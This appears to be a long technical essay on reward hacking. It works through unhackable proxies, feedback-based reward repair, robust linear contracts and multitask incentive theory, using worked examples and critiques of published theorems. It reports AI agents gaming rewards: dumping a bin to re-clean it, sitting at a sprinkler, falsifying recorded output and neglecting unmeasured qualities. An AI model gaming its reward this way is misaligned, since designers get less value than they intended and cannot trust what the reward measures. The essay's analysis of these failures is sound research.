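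Suppose we use the proxy (1, 1, 0) again, whose maximum is 2, and allow only policies that earn at least 1.9 in proxy reward. One such policy always cleans the attic and bedroom but never the kitchen. Another always cleans the bedroom and kitchen, and cleans the attic 95% of the time. Their proxy rewards are 2 and 1.95, but their true rewards are 2 and 2.95. An agent that switched from the second policy to the first would gain 0.05 in proxy reward and lose 0.95 in true reward.

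The same corollary covers nearly deterministic policies, such as those of an agent that usually takes its favourite action but sometimes explores. According to *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, it also covers the policies close to a given base policy.

### Why a finite list leaves room

Theorem 2 is more encouraging for finite sets of policies, such as all the deterministic policies of a finite MDP. For any true reward, there is a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to that reward, provided that the policies' visit counts don't all lie on one line.

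The designer can find the proxy by gradually changing the true reward toward its negative and stopping at the first new tie between policies. Going all the way would reverse every strict ranking, but a strict ranking can't reverse without passing through a tie, so none has reversed at the stopping point. The route must also avoid trivial rewards, which is always possible outside the excluded case.

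In the house, suppose the designer keeps the rewards for the attic and bedroom at 1 each and changes only the kitchen's reward $k$, which starts at 1. If she lowers $k$ to 0, cleaning only the kitchen ties with doing nothing, and below 0 it ranks lower. If she raises $k$ above 2, cleaning only the kitchen beats cleaning both the attic and the bedroom. For the eight deterministic policies, every $k$ from 0 to 2 is therefore unhackable.

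The range of values $k$ can take shrinks as the list of allowed policies grows. If the robot can set its chance of cleaning each room in steps of 10%, it has 1,331 policies, and $k$ must lie between 0.9 and 1.1. With steps of 1%, the range is 0.99 to 1.01, and with no smallest step, only $k=1$ is left, as Theorem 1 requires. A computer can store only finitely many policies, so Theorem 2 applies to real agents in principle, but their lists are so long that the proxy may have to be almost identical to the true reward. For much the same reason, Skalse writes in a summary that the finite result is unlikely to be very helpful in practice.

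The designer also can't choose freely which distinctions to drop. Suppose she doesn't care about the attic as long as the other two rooms are clean. To make "all three rooms" tie with "bedroom and kitchen", she has to set the reward for the attic to 0, but then cleaning the attic earns nothing when the other rooms are dirty either.

The condition about the line corrects the original theorem, which required only that two policies have different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), which develops a matching theory for errors in the transition model, showed that this is not enough. If there are only two policies and one is truly better, a non-trivial proxy is equivalent if it ranks them correctly and hackable if it reverses them. The same happens with a robot that can clean the attic never, half the time or always. The differences in value between these policies are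 all multiples of a single number, so if one difference is zero, they all are, and any new tie makes the proxy trivial. The paper calls the omission minor, and a list of policies that differ in more than one respect will satisfy the condition.

### Is the whole ranking too much to ask?

A designer who wants a clean house may not care how the proxy ranks the ways of leaving rooms dirty. The proxy (3, 1, 1) is hackable, because cleaning the attic earns 3 while cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen earns 2. Yet cleaning all three rooms is the only optimal policy, even if the robot can randomise. The proxy (1, 1, 0) is unhackable for the eight deterministic policies, but a robot can ignore the kitchen and still be optimal. Unhackability is thus neither necessary nor sufficient for the intended policy to be the only optimal one.

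Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call the condition "clearly too restrictive". They define hacking relative to a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. A reward counts as a proxy if it is correlated with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy gives a lower true reward than the base policy does. In a traffic simulator, average speed correlates with short commutes as long as people drive normally, so it is a reasonable proxy. This definition requires only one comparison, with the base policy, instead of comparisons between all pairs of policies, and it supports limits on how far the agent may depart from the base policy.

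Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". A dishwashing robot could in theory solve climate change instead, which would earn little proxy reward and a great deal of true reward. This possibility makes the proxy and true reward a hackable pair, even though we wouldn't expect the robot to find that policy and then switch to washing dishes. Hackable proxies also don't always lead to hacking. In experiments by Pan and colleagues, which the paper cites, optimising hand-made proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings.

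Skalse and colleagues keep the strict definition because training may stop short of the optimum. With the proxy (3, 1, 1), an agent might first learn to clean the bedroom and kitchen, then find that the attic alone earns more, and stop there. Its true reward would fall from 2 to 1, even though the best policy under the proxy is what the owner wants. Such changes can be abrupt. For example, a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah once learned to cartwheel, and scored so far above earlier agents that it broke the simulator. They worry most about simple good policies with a low proxy reward, because an agent may learn one early and lead its designer to trust the proxy.

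This is a good reason to look beyond the optimal policy, but it doesn't justify counting every misranked pair. A misranked pair does harm only if training can move from the better policy to the worse one. Skalse and colleagues accept this and suggest two weaker definitions for future work. One would ignore reversals that lower the true reward by less than some $\varepsilon$. The other would weight each reversal by how likely training is to encounter it, which requires a theory of which policies training passes through.

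### Repairing a proxy with feedback

Another approach is to correct the proxy after seeing what the agent does with it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes a method that repeats three steps.

1. Train an agent on the current reward.
2. Record runs of this agent and of a reference policy, such as one already in use, and ask people which run in each pair is better.
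3. Learn a correction that makes the proxy plus the correction agree with the answers so far, and use the sum as the next reward.

Many corrections would fit the same answers. The method favours corrections close to zero on runs the proxy already ranked correctly. Where the proxy was wrong, it favours lowering the reward of the worse run over raising the reward of the better one.

In one test, an agent in a small grid should water all the tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards standing at a sprinkler, where the tomatoes merely look watered. An agent trained on the proxy goes to the sprinkler and stays there. The reference policy waters only three tomatoes. An ordinary correction raises the rewards along the reference policy's route, and the agent copies that route without exploring the rest of the grid. Lowering the sprinkler's reward instead leaves the agent an incentive to water the other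 tomatoes.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tested the method on traffic control, pandemic lockdowns and insulin dosing. They generated the answer to each comparison from the true reward instead of asking people, using 361 comparisons per round in the tomato task and 6,241 in the pandemic task. In all four tasks, the repaired reward produced a better policy than the reference policy, and the method's final results matched or beat every alternative they tried, including learning a reward from scratch.

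Their theorem guarantees only that if the agent's policy is the same in two successive rounds, its true reward is at least as high as the reference policy's. By then, people have compared every run of this policy with every run of the reference policy, and the repaired reward agrees with all their answers. Since the policy is optimal under the repaired reward, that reward ranks none of its runs below a reference run, so people cannot have judged any of them worse.

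In the terms of Skalse and colleagues, the repaired reward and the true reward are then unhackable relative to a set of just two policies, the agent's and the reference. Even this requires strong assumptions about both people and training. People must answer without error, judging each run by how far its decisions fell short of the best possible ones, and training must always find the optimal policy. The experiments instead used noisy answers based on total reward and an algorithm that isn't guaranteed to find the optimal policy.

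The theorem doesn't show that the policy will ever stop changing, or that it will be good when it does. In one of the paper's examples, the first repair moves the agent to an option that people prefer to the reference policy's. The proxy already ranks those two options the same way, so the repairs stop, although a better option exists. A variant that explores avoids this problem. Its total shortfall grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, if the true return is a linear function of known features. The researchers didn't use this variant in their experiments because its calculations are intractable for such complex tasks.

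Further training can also take the agent to policies that nobody has compared. When the researchers trained new agents on the repaired rewards for longer than they had during the repairs, performance stayed steady or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually got worse in the insulin task. They recommend training a new agent for the same number of steps as during the repairs.

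## Guarantees against actions the designer does not know

The designer of the cleaning robot had to run new tests when she learned that it could dump its bin, and no margin over the listed actions would have protected her. Employers have a similar problem, because a worker may know ways of doing a job, or of avoiding it, that the employer has never thought of. Carroll (2015) showed in *Robustness and Linear Contracts* that an employer can still guarantee herself a profit, as long as she knows one worthwhile thing the worker can do and pays him a fixed share of what he produces.

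### The model

A principal hires an agent. She can't see what he does, only his output $y\ge 0$, which is worth $y$ to her. An *action* is a pair $(F,c)$, where $F$ is a probability distribution over output and $c\ge 0$ is the action's cost to the agent. The model doesn't describe how the agent produces the output, so it treats existing methods and those not yet invented in the same way.

A *technology* is a set of actions. The agent's true technology is $\mathcal A$, but the principal knows only a subset of it, $\mathcal A_0$. She thinks $\mathcal A$ could be any technology that contains $\mathcal A_0$, and she does not know how likely each one is. At least one known action must produce more on average than it costs.

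A *contract* $w$ sets a payment $w(y)$ for each output. Payments can't be negative, a restriction economists call limited liability. Without it, the principal could sell the agent the whole output for a fixed price. The agent knows his technology and chooses the action with the highest expected payment minus cost, which gives him a payoff of $V_A(w\mid\mathcal A)$. The principal keeps $y-w(y)$. She judges a contract by $V_P(w)$, her expected profit under the worst technology that fits what she knows.

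### What a share of the output guarantees

Suppose the contract pays the agent a share $\alpha$ of the output, so that $w(y)=\alpha y$.

1. The agent's payoff is at least $V_A(w\mid\mathcal A_0)$, what he could get from his best known action. Having more options can't hurt him, because he can ignore them.
2. His expected payment is at least as large as his payoff, because no action has a negative cost.
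3. Whatever the output, the principal keeps $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ times what she pays him.

It follows that

$$V_P(w)\;\ge\;\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,V_A(w\mid\mathcal A_0).$$

In Carroll's example, the agent receives a third of the output and has a known action that would give him a payoff of 400. Any action he prefers to it must give him at least 400. The principal keeps two thirds, twice what she pays him, so she can expect at least 800.

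The formula also shows which share to offer. Suppose the only known action produces 100 on average and costs the agent 25. With a share $\alpha$, his payoff from it is $100\alpha-25$, and the principal's guarantee is

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,(100\alpha-25)=125-100\alpha-\frac{25}{\alpha}.$$

The guarantee is largest at $\alpha=\sqrt{25/100}=\tfrac12$, where it equals 25. A share of 0.4 guarantees only 22.5, because the agent gains so little from the known action that he may choose a poor alternative. A share of 0.75 guarantees only 16.7, because the principal keeps just a quarter of the output.

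If the agent is paid half the output and takes the known action, the principal keeps 50. The guarantee is lower because the agent might have a free action that produces slightly more than 50. He would prefer it, since half of that output is more than the 25 he nets from the known action, and the principal would keep only about 25. Novikov's explanation of the theorem, that any unknown action that benefits the agent also benefits the principal, is therefore too strong, since this action benefits the agent but halves the principal's profit. The contract limits her loss from such actions but doesn't prevent it.

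Protecting against unknown actions is expensive for the principal. If she were certain that the agent had only the known action, she could pay him 25 on average and keep 75.

### How an unknown action defeats a bonus

Suppose the known action produces 150 half of the time and 50 otherwise. The principal replaces the half share with a bonus of 100 for any output of at least 100. Under the known action, both contracts pay the agent 50 on average and leave the principal 50.

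Now suppose the agent can also produce exactly 100 at no cost. Under the bonus contract, he does so every time, collects 100 and leaves the principal nothing. Under the half share, he also switches to this action, but the principal keeps 50. The bonus contract guarantees her nothing because an action can earn the whole bonus with an output no larger than the bonus.

When the designer has full knowledge, a contract like this can be the better choice. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, give an example with three known actions in which the best contract pays only for the highest output and earns the principal 3.5, while the best contract that pays a share of output earns her 3. They warn that such finely tuned contracts are sensitive to small errors in the costs and probabilities.

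### Why no other fixed contract does better

Carroll proves that no contract has a higher guarantee than the best share, as long as the principal doesn't choose her contract at random. A short proof in an appendix, which Lucas Maestri suggested, compares any contract with the share that would pay the agent the same average amount for the known action.

In the example, take any contract that pays 50 on average for the known action, and compare it with a half share.

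1. Suppose that under the half share, some unknown action that produces 60 on average tempts the agent away. It pays him 30 and leaves the principal 30.
2. Under the other contract, the agent might have a different unknown action with the same cost. With probability 0.6 it has the same results as the known action, and otherwise it produces nothing.
3. This action pays him at least $0.6\times50=30$, so it tempts him away too. The principal keeps at most $0.6\times50=30$.

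Therefore, for any bad outcome under the half share, the other contract allows one that is equally bad. The same argument works for every average payment, and the best share guarantees 25, so no contract guarantees more than 25.

This comparison assumes that the agent might have the action in step 2. Carroll notes that the result still holds if the agent has at most one unknown action, provided that action could be anything, but not if every unknown action must resemble a known one. It also holds if the principal knows a minimum cost for each level of average output, which rules out producing large amounts for free. The guarantee does not depend on these assumptions. If the principal can rule out some unknown actions, a share still guarantees her at least as much as before, but another contract might guarantee more.

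Later work has tested how far the result extends. Walton and Carroll (2022), in *A General Framework for Robust Contracting Models*, consider a principal who pays a supervisor, who in turn hires the agent. A share is still the best contract if the supervisor knows everything the agent can do, but not always if the supervisor knows only what the principal knows and prepares for the worst. In a version Dütting and colleagues describe, the principal knows every action's cost and average output but not the full distribution of output, and a share is again best. *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion when the principal is unsure how effort translates into results.

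A reward designer can usually watch one agent and then revise the reward for the next. Liu (2022), in *Robust Contracts with Exploration*, models a principal who hires a series of agents and adjusts the contract after seeing which action each one takes. Paying a share of output remains optimal, but the best first share depends on what she may learn. Liu works this out for two agents and a single known action. If new actions can appear between agents but old ones never disappear, she should start with a larger share than she would offer a single agent, because this makes it harder for valuable actions to stay hidden. If both agents have exactly the same actions, she should start with a smaller share. The first agent's choice then rules out every action he would have preferred, so she can safely offer the second agent the same contract.

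### Drawing the share at random

The principal can improve her guarantee by drawing the share at random and telling the agent the result before he acts. This helps because the agent's unknown actions stay the same whichever share she draws. In the example, the worst case for a share of 0.5 is a free action that produces slightly more than 50. With a share of 0.6, the agent would earn about 30 from that action and 35 from the known one, so he would take the known one and the principal would keep 40.

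Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts*, found the best way to randomise. Write $V_A(\alpha)$ for the agent's payoff from his best known action under a share $\alpha$. The highest possible guarantee is

$$\max_{\alpha}\;\frac{V_A(\alpha)}{-\ln(1-\alpha)} .$$

For the action that produces 100 and costs 25, the maximum is at $\alpha^*\approx0.618$ and the guarantee is about 38.2, compared with 25 for the best fixed share. The principal draws a share between 0 and $\alpha^*$, and the probability that it is at most $\alpha$ is $\ln(1-\alpha)/\ln(1-\alpha^*)$. About 30% of the time, the share is below 0.25, so the known action would pay the agent less than it costs.

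If the known action costs 90 instead of 25, the best fixed share guarantees 0.26 and the best random contract about 2.04, nearly eight times as much. This ratio grows without limit as the cost approaches 100, although both guarantees shrink to zero.

These figures are averages over the draw, so a principal who hires one agent may do worse. Peng and Tang (2024), in *Optimal Robust Contract Design*, point out that randomising achieves nothing if an adversary can choose the agent's actions after seeing the contract. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that a draw made just before the agent receives his contract shouldn't affect what is physically possible. Their argument is reasonable for an agent whose abilities are already settled, but less so for one who starts looking for tricks once he knows how he will be paid.

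### When the agent can try several projects

In Carroll's model the agent acts once. *Robust Contracting for Sequential Search* (Durandard, Vaidya and Xu, 2025) lets the agent try projects one after another, pay the cost of each and hand over a single result. The best contracts then resemble debt. In the simplest one, the principal keeps everything up to a fixed amount and the agent keeps the rest.

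Suppose the principal knows one project, which costs the agent 25 and produces 200 half of the time and nothing otherwise. Its average surplus is $100-25=75$. Under a debt contract of 150, the agent gets 50 if the project succeeds. That is 25 on average, just enough to cover his cost, and the principal gets $150\times\tfrac12=75$. (The model assumes that an agent who is indifferent does what the principal prefers.)

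An unknown safe project can't reduce this guarantee. If it produces less than 150, the agent earns nothing by stopping there, so he still tries the known project. If it produces more than 150, he may stop, but the principal then receives the full 150.

Under a half share, he stops too early. Suppose he finds a free project that produces slightly more than 100. He can already keep slightly more than 50, and trying the known project would give him a half chance of raising that to 100. His expected gain is slightly less than the cost of 25, so he stops and the principal gets about 50. No other share guarantees her more.

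If the agent can act only once, the same debt contract guarantees nothing. The known project gives the agent an average payoff of zero, so he would prefer a free project that produces 200 one time in a thousand and nothing otherwise. That project pays him 0.05 on average and leaves the principal 0.15. The principal can therefore choose the best form of contract without a list of the agent's actions, but she needs to know whether he can keep searching.

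### From wages to rewards

A reward function resembles a contract, since both attach a payoff to results. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) traces this comparison to Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, who in 2019 explained reward hacking as the result of an incomplete contract. But Carroll's theorem is about wages, and its application to reward functions is an inference from the proof, not a published theorem.

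The main difference is that wages come out of the principal's profit, while a reward is only a number and costs the designer nothing. She keeps all of the output, where "output" now means everything of value that the agent brings about. Suppose the agent's reward is $\alpha y$ and it also has some cost of its own, such as a penalty for using energy. If the best known action produces $y_0$ on average and costs $c_0$, any action the agent prefers satisfies

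$$\alpha\,\mathbb E[y]\;\ge\;\alpha\,\mathbb E[y]-c\;\ge\;\alpha y_0-c_0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathbb E[y]\;\ge\;y_0-\frac{c_0}{\alpha}.$$

With an output of 100 and a cost of 25, the guarantee is 50 when $\alpha=\tfrac12$ and 97.5 when $\alpha=10$. A reward designer can make $\alpha$ large because, unlike a principal, she has no wage bill to balance against the agent's motivation. She also doesn't need random shares or debt, which limit what the principal gives up.

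The textbook reinforcement learner has no costs of its own, so the guarantee is the full 100 for any positive $\alpha$. Novikov's explanation is then correct: an unknown action that raises the agent's payoff also raises the designer's.

The cleaning robot's repaired reward, which is given for every step that ends with the room clean, provides this kind of guarantee. If the owner values clean steps, an optimal robot must give her at least as much value as the intended policy does, even if it can dump its bin or do something she has never imagined, so she doesn't have to test these actions. The original reward guarantees only that an optimal robot cleans at least as many times as the intended policy does, and a robot that dumps and cleans forever satisfies that guarantee.

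An agent can choose a worse action even if the reward rises whenever the value rises. Suppose the reward is the square root of the value, and the known action produces 256 half of the time and nothing otherwise. Its average value is 128 and its average reward is 8. An unknown action that always produces 65 has a reward of about 8.06, so the agent switches and the average value falls by almost half. When results are uncertain, only a reward proportional to the value, apart from an added constant, rules out such losses for every possible action.

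Such a reward is equivalent to the true reward in the sense of Skalse and colleagues, because it ranks all policies the same way. The guarantee therefore doesn't make a simplified proxy safe. To use it, the designer has to measure everything she values, although she doesn't need to list the agent's actions.

### Where the proof breaks

Each step of Carroll's derivation relies on a condition that can fail. The table uses the earlier example, in which the principal pays the agent half of the output, a known action gives the agent 25, and the principal is guaranteed 25. In each row, the agent expects more than 25 from an unknown action and takes it.

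| What goes wrong | Unknown action | Agent expects | Principal gets | Step that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something besides output matters | Produces 60 for free but breaks a vase worth 200 | 30 | −170 | What she keeps of the output is her whole payoff |
| Output can be negative, but payments can't | Produces 200 or −1,000 with equal probability, for free | 50 | −450 | She keeps as much as she pays |
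| The agent falsifies the output | Produces nothing, but the record shows 60 | 30 | −30 | She keeps as much as she pays |
| The agent enjoys the action | Produces nothing, but is worth 30 to him | 30 | 0 | His payment is at least his payoff |
| The agent misjudges the action | Produces 10 for free, but he expects 60 | 30 | 5 | His payoff is at least 25 |

Negative output is the easiest of these problems for a reward designer to solve. Carroll's principal can't charge the agent for a loss, so if she knows the worst possible output, she has to pay a share of everything above it. If the worst is −1,000, a half share pays the agent 500 for producing nothing. A reward designer can make the reward negative instead, so it stays proportional to the value and she doesn't need to know how bad the worst outcome is. But if she clips negative rewards to zero, as in the table's second row, the agent gets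 the same reward for a disaster as for producing nothing.

Falsified output is harder to deal with, because the reward then depends on the recorded output instead of the actual output. Even for wage contracts, *Ex-post moral hazard and manipulation-proof contracts* (2021) finds conditions under which the best contract lets the agent manipulate the results.

An agent that enjoys some of its actions corresponds to one with preferences of its own, like the agents Bergemann and colleagues consider. Carroll can allow for these private benefits if the principal knows an upper limit on them and some known action is worth enough to outweigh that limit. He says the model isn't suitable when the benefits could be very large, for instance when the agent could steal all the output.

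Small mistakes by the agent do limited damage. *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses* (2025) studies agents that may choose any action whose payoff is within $\delta$ of the best. Allowing for such choices in Carroll's derivation lowers the agent's guaranteed payoff by $\delta$ and the principal's by $\delta(1-\alpha)/\alpha$. With a half share and $\delta=5$, the principal's guarantee falls by 5, to 20.

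The table's last row shows that a mistaken belief about what an action does can cause a much larger loss. Carroll assumes that the principal and the agent agree on the risks of every action. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) drops this assumption for agents in a Markov decision process. The principal knows the true transition probabilities and infers the agent's wrong model from its behaviour. To do this, she needs a finite list of the models the agent might have, so she must list possible beliefs instead of possible actions.

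Even an agent that makes no mistakes and has no preferences of its own could break the vase. Kambhampati and colleagues note that their result extends to output with several dimensions if the contract pays a share of the value the principal places on all of them together. The robot's owner would then have to measure and assign a value to everything in the house that the robot could affect, including things she doesn't know it can reach.

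## When new tools affect things the reward does not measure

The owner of a cleaning robot can't measure everything it might touch, so the reward she gives it will leave things out. Economists have studied the same problem in ordinary jobs, where an employer can measure some of the work and has to trust the employee to do the rest.

### Paying for one task out of two

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. The paper gives conditions under which the critics are right and a fixed wage is best.

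Suppose a homeowner hires a builder to remodel her home. She can measure whether he finishes on time but not how careful he is. For a fixed wage, he will work eight hours a day, and he doesn't mind how he divides them. If he spends $t_1$ hours on careful work and $t_2$ on keeping to the schedule, the day is worth $100\sqrt{t_1t_2}$ dollars to her. She asks for four hours of each and gets \$400 of value.

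Now she adds a small bonus for speed. Working carefully and working quickly take the builder the same effort per hour, but only the hours he spends on speed earn him anything extra, so he stops taking care. Even if the bonus persuades him to work ten hours, the day's work is worth nothing to her. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that when effort is interchangeable in this way and the job is worthless without the unmeasured part, the best linear contract has no bonus. They offer this as a reason why home remodelling contracts seldom reward builders for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive.

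In less extreme cases, some incentive pay is worthwhile. Suppose an extra unit of measured work is worth 10 to the employer, an extra unit of unmeasured work is worth 8, and each unit of measured work displaces half a unit of unmeasured work. If risk doesn't matter, the best rate of pay is $10-8\times\tfrac12=6$ per unit of measured work. If each unit displaces 1.5 units instead, the best rate is $-2$, so the employer should discourage measured work. If the two tasks make each other easier, the best rate is above 10.

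The fixed wage doesn't carry over to the textbook reinforcement learner, which has no reason to do anything if every action earns the same reward. Another of the paper's remedies is for the employer to forbid activities that compete for the worker's attention, and Holmstrom and Milgrom find that she should be strictest when the main job is hard to measure. The designer of a software agent could apply this remedy by withholding a tool.

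### Contracts with missing terms

The homeowner at least knows that she cares about careful work, but often an employer doesn't think of everything she cares about until something goes wrong. Economists call a contract complete if it fixes the agent's reward for every action in every possible circumstance, and they accept that almost no real contract does so. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a seemingly complete agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for \$200. It has no term for a hurricane that destroys the crop, or for rotten peas.

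They argue that reward functions are incomplete for much the same reasons. Designers can't foresee every circumstance, find it too much work to cover all the ones they can foresee, and don't know how to turn some of their wishes into a reward that an algorithm can learn from. They therefore treat misspecified rewards as normal. They also apply the multitask model to a self-driving car. Its designer can reliably reward speed but not letting other drivers merge, so she may do better to make the reward for speed weaker than she could.

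People manage with incomplete contracts because courts, customs and reputations supply the missing terms. Suppose a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room, and later someone puts a vase in its path. If the robot is rewarded only for moving boxes, it will knock the vase over. A person hired on the same terms will walk around it, because she knows that she could lose money, her job or her peace of mind if she breaks it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution for AI will need agents that can consult such outside norms. A fixed rule against side effects would not work, because breaking the vase is acceptable if the boxes hold urgently needed medical equipment.

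### Proxies that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that, under certain conditions, the loss from leaving a term out of the reward has no limit. In their model, the world has several attributes, and a human values more of each. The proxy reward counts only some of them. Because resources are limited, raising every attribute eventually becomes impossible, but lowering one frees resources for another.

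So if the agent settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum. Otherwise the agent could lower one of them further and raise the proxy by using the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy includes.

Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer values the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The proxy counts only the first two. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement each start at 1 and diversity and well-being each start at 7, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources evenly from diversity and well-being to revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, when all four equal 5. The proxy then keeps rising to its maximum of about 14.1, but by that point diversity and well-being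 are at zero and the total has also fallen to about 14.1.

The loss stops there because the constraint squares each attribute, so a negative attribute uses up resources too. The general theorem assumes instead that lowering an attribute always frees resources. Optimising an incomplete proxy then eventually brings utility down to any given level $u$ or below, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this guarantee holds for every incomplete proxy exactly when, for every $u$, the states that are both possible and worth at least $u$ form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this condition means that any big enough change to the world must be either impossible or bad.

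That condition can fail. If two attributes can add up to at most 10 and the human values their sum, the agent can move resources from one to the other forever without doing harm, because harm requires trades that get worse as they continue.

The theorem also assumes that the agent can raise the proxy as high as resources allow. A robot that can't reach the vase can't sacrifice it to go faster, but a new tool may let it do so even though the reward hasn't changed.

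Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. If the agent holds every omitted attribute constant, any gain in a suitable proxy is a real gain, but someone must first work out how to hold constant many attributes that nobody has listed. Alternatively, the human can keep changing the proxy so that it always counts the attributes that add the most value per unit of resources. In the example, those are revenue and engagement until all four attributes reach 5, when she should stop. This works only if the human reacts quickly enough and the agent never wastes resources. If the agent might destroy much diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once.

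### When the evaluation covers only some qualities

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply the multitask model to AI agents and ask what happens as the agents gain tools. They start from five axioms, which they expect no alignment researcher to deny.

1. The quality of the agent's work has $N\ge2$ dimensions, such as accuracy and brevity.
2. The evaluation has only $K$ dimensions, fewer than $N$.
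3. The agent responds to the evaluation.
4. The agent has a limited amount of effort to divide among the dimensions.
5. With $T$ tools that it can combine, quality has at least $T+\alpha T(T-1)/2$ dimensions, for some constant $\alpha$ above 0 and at most 1.

The proof also needs a specific model of behaviour. Let $w_i$ be the weight the designer gives to dimension $i$, and let $r_i$ be its weight in the evaluation. Effort $e_i$ produces quality $g_i(e_i)$, with diminishing returns. The agent acts as if it maximised $\sum_i\tilde w_i\,g_i(e_i)$, where

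$$\tilde w_i=\begin{cases}\lambda r_i+(1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if the evaluation covers } i,\\ (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if it does not.}\end{cases}$$

The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, measures how much the evaluation influences the agent's behaviour. The rest of the influence comes from the designer's goal, which the agent has absorbed in training. The distortion index of a dimension is $D_i=\tilde w_i/w_i$, the agent's weight on that dimension divided by the designer's.

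Suppose a coding agent has 10 units of effort to divide between making its code work and making it readable. Each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it, and the designer gives both a weight of 1. Her tests cover only whether the code works, with $r_1=1$, and $\lambda=\tfrac12$. The index is then 1 for working code and 0.5 for readable code. The designer wants the agent to spend 5 units on each, but it spends 8 on making the code work and 2 on making it readable, so the total quality is 4.24 instead of 4.47.

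Proposition 1 generalises this. The agent never puts more than the ideal effort into a dimension the evaluation omits, and the designer gets less than the best possible value. This is because every omitted dimension has an index of $1-\lambda$, while every covered one has a higher index. Total effort is fixed, so the dimensions with the lowest index must lose some of it. The paper's statement does not account for the case where the ideal is to put all effort into a covered dimension. The agent may then do exactly that, and the designer loses nothing.

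The designer in this model gets less than she could but still gets something, because a neglected dimension can fall no lower than zero effort and zero quality. The model can't represent the broken vase, since the agent can neglect things but can't damage them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do allow damage, and compare the result with the world before the agent acted. However, their theorem concerns what happens when optimisation runs to its limit, while Wang and Huang's applies to any amount of effort.

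Wang and Huang want designers to calculate the index before they deploy an agent. They can find the weights $r_i$ by checking how a reward model's score responds to each quality, and estimate $w_i$ by asking experts or users. The dimensions with the lowest index are then the ones to watch. But the corollary that puts the dividing line between too much effort and too little at 1 is wrong. In the example, working code has an index of 1 and still gets 8 units of effort instead of 5. With $r_1=0.8$ its index falls to 0.9, and the agent still spends 7.6 units on it. The correct dividing line depends on the value of an extra unit of effort to the agent and to the designer, and in the original example it is about 0.79. The designer can also only rank dimensions she has named, so the index doesn't cover a vase she hasn't thought of.

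A second problem is that an evaluation can satisfy Wang and Huang's second axiom without distorting the agent's effort. They write that the axiom puts no restriction on the evaluation's form, as long as it has fewer dimensions than quality. Suppose the coding agent receives a single score equal to $\sqrt{e_1}+\sqrt{e_2}$, the designer's whole objective. The evaluation has one dimension and quality has two, yet the agent puts 5 units of effort into each, with no distortion. Wang and Huang correctly object that a single score controls only one direction in the space of qualities, but a perfect score controls the one the designer cares about, as a share of the whole output does in Carroll's contracts. The distortion in their proof comes from omitting something valuable, not from the low number of dimensions. Real evaluations omit a great deal, so the practical worry remains.

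### Why tools outrun the tests

The fifth axiom describes how tools add to what a designer must check. For each tool, she must check at least whether the agent uses it properly. Some pairs need a further check, such as whether the output of one tool is a suitable input for the other. The number of pairs grows faster than the number of tools. If half of all pairs interact and the designer can make three checks per tool, she can no longer check everything once there are more than nine tools.

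| Tools | Quality dimensions | Checks she can afford | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 12 | All |
| 20 | 115 | 60 | 52% |
| 100 | 2,575 | 300 | 12% |

Proposition 2 states that coverage falls towards zero as tools are added if the evaluation budget grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools. This follows by simple arithmetic from the axiom and the assumption that each dimension uses at least some minimum amount of the evaluation budget.

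Both assumptions are open to doubt. Wang and Huang defend a constant $\alpha$ by arguing that there would be no point in combining tools if none of them interacted. But if each tool interacts with just five others, however many tools there are, combining them is still useful. The number of interacting pairs then grows only in proportion to the number of tools, so a budget that grows at the same rate can keep up.

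Checking may also take less work than in the model, because one test can cover many interactions at once. NIST, the American standards institute, reports that software failures involve only a small number of factors. Testers can therefore cover every combination of a few settings instead of every full combination, and the number of tests needed to cover all pairs grows only with the logarithm of the number of settings. This evidence is about ordinary software faults, though, and an agent that searches for reward might find a rare combination of many settings that the tests skip.

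Proposition 2 concludes that, with enough tools, distortion exceeds that of any system with a given level of coverage. This step assumes that distortion always rises as coverage falls. Wang and Huang cite Proposition 1 for that, but Proposition 1 doesn't prove it, and it can be false in their own model. The coding example shows this when it has many equally important dimensions instead of two. If the evaluation covers a share $k$ of them, each with a reward weight of 1, the agent achieves a fraction $(1+k)/\sqrt{1+3k}$ of the best possible value. The middle column below gives the resulting loss. In the last column, the designer instead keeps the total reward weight constant, so each remaining check counts for more as coverage falls.

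| Share of dimensions covered | Loss with a weight of 1 per check | Loss with a constant total weight |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0% | 0% |
| One half | 5% | 11% |
| One third | 6% | 18% |
| One hundredth | 0.5% | 80% |

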